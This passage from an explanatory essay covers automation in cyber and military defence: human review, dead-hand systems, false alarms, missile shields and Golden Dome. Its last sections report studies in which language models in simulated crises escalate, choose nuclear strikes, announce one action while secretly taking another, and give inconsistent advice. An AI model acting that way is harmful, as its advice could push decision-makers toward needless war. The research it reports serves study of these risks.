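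Rotation is a better remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. For security analysts, this could mean working one day in ten without AI. If the AI lets an analyst handle 24 cases a day instead of three, that day would reduce her output by about 9%. The AI could keep working in the background and show her its verdict only after she had reached her own. She would then get feedback on her decisions, and the company would stay protected while she practised.

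Working on live cases also keeps analysts familiar with the current state of the network, which a simulator can't do. But Bainbridge bases the case for regular practice on what psychologists know about skill and memory, not on a trial of rotation.

A full drill, in which the whole team works without AI, can reveal problems that individual practice may miss, such as old detection rules that no longer match the network or a password known only to someone who has left. Protection is weaker during the drill. If an electricity company expects to lose an extra £20,000 for each day without its AI, four one-day drills a year would cost an expected £80,000, plus staff time.

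The company could avoid that exposure by using a simulated network. Bainbridge points out that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so it should teach general ways to tackle unfamiliar problems. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board similarly wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The board drew this advice from the accidents rather than from an experiment.

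None of this helps if there are too few people to take over. An AI might investigate 1,000 alarms a day that would take a person three hours each. Replacing it completely would require 375 analysts working eight-hour days, which hardly any organisation could afford. If people investigated only the 20 most serious alarms, eight analysts would be enough. The people taking over would therefore have to do less than the AI did, and the organisation should decide beforehand which alarms matter most and which services it would disconnect. While the AI works, the eight analysts can review its verdicts and take turns working without it, so their salaries already cover much of the practice. A full drill would show whether eight are enough.

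### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can reply that people also fail, and that automated systems should be judged against the human error rate. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Trusting the system would have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues note that the US Navy gave more weight to human judgement with Aegis than the army did with Patriot.

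The useful comparison is between the AI working alone and the AI with a person checking it. Let $e$ be the share of yes-or-no decisions that the AI gets wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The reviewer reduces the number of errors when

$$f < \frac{ec}{1-e}.$$

The table shows this limit for a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's mistakes.

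| Decisions the AI gets wrong | Correct decisions the reviewer can overrule before doing more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

If the AI is wrong once in a thousand decisions, a reviewer who wrongly overrules more than about one in 2,000 of its correct decisions does more harm than good. A person tired from approving alarms all day could easily make that many mistakes. This is a serious argument against requiring people to approve every routine action.

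It is weaker when some mistakes do much more harm than others. If missing one of the AI's mistakes does 100 times as much harm as overruling a correct decision, the limit in the middle row rises from 0.5% to about 50%. A bank can therefore justify a human check before its AI disconnects every customer, even if the person often causes a needless delay. In missile defence, either kind of mistake can kill people, so extra caution doesn't always make people safer.

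Comparing error rates while the AI is working also isn't enough to decide whether to keep people as a fallback. If the AI stops, or an attacker turns it against its users, the choice is between people and no defence. Analysts who catch 60% of intruders are worse than an AI that catches 95%, but much better than nobody. A company whose AI makes fewer mistakes than its analysts could reasonably stop asking them to approve routine actions, but still pay them to practise doing the work without the AI.

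## Whether automated military defence makes war more likely

An automated military defence meant to prevent war could start one by mistake. A country can't recall a ballistic missile the way a hospital can reconnect a computer that its AI wrongly disconnected, and the country's enemy would have only minutes to work out what the launch meant.

How great this danger is depends on the machine's job.

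| Job | Why speed matters | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Leaders need time to decide | Convince them of an attack that isn't happening |
| Interception | A late shot misses | Destroy an aircraft or a harmless rocket |
| Retaliation | The attack may kill the leaders or cut their communications | Start a nuclear war |

Interception is the easiest military task to justify automating, and nuclear retaliation is the hardest. No two heavily automated armed forces have fought each other, so the evidence comes from Cold War false alarms, a few war games and experiments with language models.

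### Minutes to decide

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. In that time, officers would have to confirm the attack and reach the president, who would have to choose a response and send the order.

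Lowther and McGiffin, who specialise in nuclear deterrence, fear that an enemy might attack if it thought the president would not have time to respond. They suggest an AI system that would detect an attack, select one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and order the launch. An enemy that expected retaliation even after killing the president would have little to gain from a surprise attack.

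Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more of them survived an attack, strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or station fast missiles near its rivals to frighten them into negotiating. They don't insist on the AI system, and they admit it would be hard to train, because nobody can practise nuclear war the way a program practises Go. But they returned to the idea about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing the growth of China's arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats.

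Automation might also make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because people have less control over those systems. The same lack of control would make a false alarm more dangerous.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the military leadership failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but did not adopt it. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former Russian missile commander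 who said that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it.

Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the American proposal would act on the AI's assessment of incoming missiles. A Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter could ignore a doubtful warning, because the country could still retaliate if he was wrong. Assured retaliation makes war less likely when it gives leaders a reason to wait, but they can't wait if the system launches on warning.

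People can provide the same assurance. Every British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. American submarines would also survive a surprise attack, but their crews would need someone to send the order to fire. Protecting communications better and authorising more people to give that order would address this problem without AI. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied to Lowther and McGiffin that the United States should not pursue a dead hand.

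### What an alarm means

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%.$$

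Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, the system would give about 100 false alarms and probably detect the one real attack. If it retaliated automatically, it would probably start a war by mistake within a few years.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Figures above | 1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 9% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality agrees | 91% |
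| A second system agrees, but a fifth of each system's false alarms have a shared cause | 5% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100 per day | 91% |

As with other defences, a second system helps much less if both can make the same mistake. The last row helps to explain why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Leaders would have good reason to believe the alarm, but it would be false about one time in eleven. If they overestimated the chance of an attack, they would be even more likely to believe the alarm.

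Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a command bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

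Petrov knew that the United States would be unlikely to begin a nuclear war with five missiles when it had over a thousand. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had problems, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The computer checked for light that resembled a missile's exhaust and did not factor in how a war would probably start.

His reasoning about the number of missiles can be put into the same calculation. Suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five would then lower the probability that the attack was real from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

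Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false, and another officer might have passed on the warning. People have also misread correct information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 before shooting down an Iranian airliner.

Programmers could give an AI Petrov's rule that a warning of only a few missiles is probably false. But an enemy who learned of the rule could open with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders. It is also hard to list in advance every fact that might expose a false alarm. This difficulty is the best reason to keep a person in the decision, provided that the person has evidence from outside the warning system.

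Evidence that a missile warning is false may be getting harder to find. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over Korea would probably pass through automated processing, the merging of data from several sensors, and networked command systems before it reached a decision-maker. Each layer makes the warning faster but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. A general who sees only the final result can't weigh the evidence behind it, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a Soviet alert of an American missile attack to be false.

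### When two defences react to each other

Two automated defences could also escalate a small clash before anyone understood what had happened. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people, while some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar". It warns that people might lose the ability to limit a war and find it harder to end one. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related worry about "flash wars".

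The term "flash war" refers to the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered the same afternoon. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades, but nobody has similar authority over two opposing armies.

Automated defences could escalate a conflict even if they are designed for restraint. Suppose each side programs its system to answer an attack with 90% of the force it detects. If both systems measured force accurately, the fighting would soon stop. But if each overestimates the other's force by 20%, it answers with 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times the force used against it. At one response every ten seconds, the exchange would grow tenfold in five minutes. If people took an hour to approve each response, they would have time to discover the error before firing back.

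In this case, the systems' speed lets a small measurement error grow into a large battle, but that speed would do no harm if both sides measured correctly. A cap on the total force each system could use without approval would also stop the battle from growing, though each side would risk the enemy having set a higher cap.

RAND, an American research institute, explored such risks in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its war game set China against the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future where all sides had many autonomous weapons. Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

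The American and Japanese players held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans didn't understand why, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

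RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. Fukuda's account suggests that the escalation came at least as much from misunderstanding, and from players thinking that attacking an unmanned ship or aircraft carried little risk. The automatic missile defences themselves provoked no attack.

RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could reconsider and fewer would die. In its war game, Japan and the United States mostly fought this way, but this left the initiative to China. An armed force that follows the safer policy may therefore come under pressure to abandon it. As Fukuda points out, a war game's outcome depends on who plays it, so a single game can show a possible route to war but not how likely it is.

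### When a good defence looks like a threat

A missile shield can make an opponent more willing to strike first, even if the shield never malfunctions. Suppose country A has 100 nuclear missiles. Country B could destroy 80 of them in a surprise attack and has a shield that can stop 30. If A fires first, 70 of its missiles get through. If A waits and B attacks, A has 20 missiles left and the shield can stop them all. A therefore has a reason to fire early in a crisis, because the shield can stop its retaliation but not a full attack.

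AI could help a rival to find a country's hidden missiles and to intercept those that survive an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried about AI's use in finding missiles. If countries came to believe that AI had made their nuclear forces vulnerable, they might take drastic steps, even if the AI was less capable than they feared.

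Fujimoto and Benz list better defences among the developments that made the Cold War unstable, along with larger weapons and missiles with several warheads. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002.

A threatened country can build more missiles or hide them better instead of striking first. This is expensive and may cause an arms race, but it reduces the pressure to fire early. A small missile shield can also make war less likely. If a warning showed five missiles and interceptors could probably stop them, a president would have less reason to retaliate before knowing whether the warning was true.

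This advantage is greatest for a shield that can stop an accidental launch or a small attack but not a large power's retaliation. But a shield small enough to reassure Russia might still threaten North Korea's much smaller arsenal. Rivals also have to judge how much the shield may grow, because adding interceptors takes less time than replacing a nuclear force.

### Language models in simulated crises

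Armed forces may well use language models to summarise intelligence or suggest responses, though they are unlikely to use them to aim interceptors. Researchers have therefore tested how these models behave in simulated wars.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of how language models behave in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries, which interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and built up their arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now badly out of date, but some later studies found similar behaviour.

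*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by AI models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. The experts are a useful but imperfect standard, because people in a war game also know that nobody will die.

In Payne's 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games as the leaders of nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more violent one, and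 only that side was informed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the accident rule produced the other two by escalating less extreme nuclear actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model made a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

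Deadlines seem to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. When it faced a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed. Even so, a test without a deadline would have given a misleading impression of the model.

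The games also encouraged aggression. In the prompts, one leader was described as unpredictable, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The results show that the models could plan and carry out nuclear escalation in a game with winners and losers, but not how often they would recommend it to a real president.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the countries and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

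Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per choice. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of a continuing conflict and from differences between the models and scenarios. A low rate of nuclear use in single questions therefore doesn't show that the risk would be low if officers consulted a model throughout a long crisis.

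The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some attempts and something milder on others. An officer who asked a question only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

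The models also recommended nuclear threats or attacks more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when they advised the United States (10%). This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. But an intelligence agency that used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might expect an attack that wasn't coming, which would make the false-alarm problem worse.

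Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the country was already winning and had no need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt included an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%, compared with 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. Five other models launched a strike in most runs regardless of language.

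These experiments are good evidence that a model's restraint in one test may not carry over to another. They can't show whether AI advice would make a real war more likely, because a president could reject the advice. A better test would put officers through the same simulated crisis, including a false alarm, and give only half of them an AI adviser. If the advised officers chose to attack more often, the advice would be dangerous even though people made every decision. Jensen and colleagues also call for research on people working with these models.

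### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command, although it doesn't say that a machine would order it.

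These promises cover the final decision much more fully than the warnings and advice that shape it. A state would still be keeping its promise if its president had six minutes to respond to a single alarm by choosing among three options selected by software. Other countries also can't check whether a state is keeping its promise, because command software is secret and the state could change it overnight.

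American law only weakly limits the role of AI in nuclear launches. The defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have forbidden spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control, but the Congress of the time did not pass it.

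For other weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it eases approval of systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Claude rather than accept Anthropic's ban on using it for lethal autonomous warfare.

Fujimoto and Benz report that the United States plans to connect its nuclear command system to a wider military network that uses AI to organise and analyse information. This could give leaders more complete information and more time. It could also let one error or intrusion affect both conventional and nuclear information, so that two warnings that seemed independent had the same cause.

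### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, for the whole United States. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning, and ways to destroy missiles before launch.

A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes. Satellites need part of that time to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor needs most of the rest to reach it, which leaves very little time for a person to approve the shot. AI could combine data from many satellites, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to targets. The Missile Defense Agency has asked companies to use AI where possible in work that supports the US missile shield. But the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret, so outsiders can't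 tell how much of the firing decision it intends to automate.

Hitting missiles so early creates a new kind of false alarm, because a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile during the first minutes of flight. The world now launches more than 250 rockets into orbit each year. If the system fired at one harmless rocket in 10,000, it would do so about once every 40 years. Even one such error could be grave if, for example, the rocket was Chinese and had astronauts aboard. Operators could require approval for every shot in peacetime and allow automatic fire only in a crisis, but mistakes would then be most likely during a crisis, when they would be most dangerous.

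Russia and China called the project destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. The plan to destroy missiles before launch gives them a particular reason to worry, because it combines a shield with the ability to attack their forces first. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, which removed a legal barrier to Russia responding to the shield with more warheads.

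The United States could reduce the danger of false alarms without giving up the shield. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. China notified Washington before its missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, although no standing agreement required it to. Extending such notices to every large rocket launch would give warning systems some of the context that Petrov had to supply himself, at almost no cost. A country planning an attack could send a false notice, so the shield's operators would still have to check where the rocket was heading.
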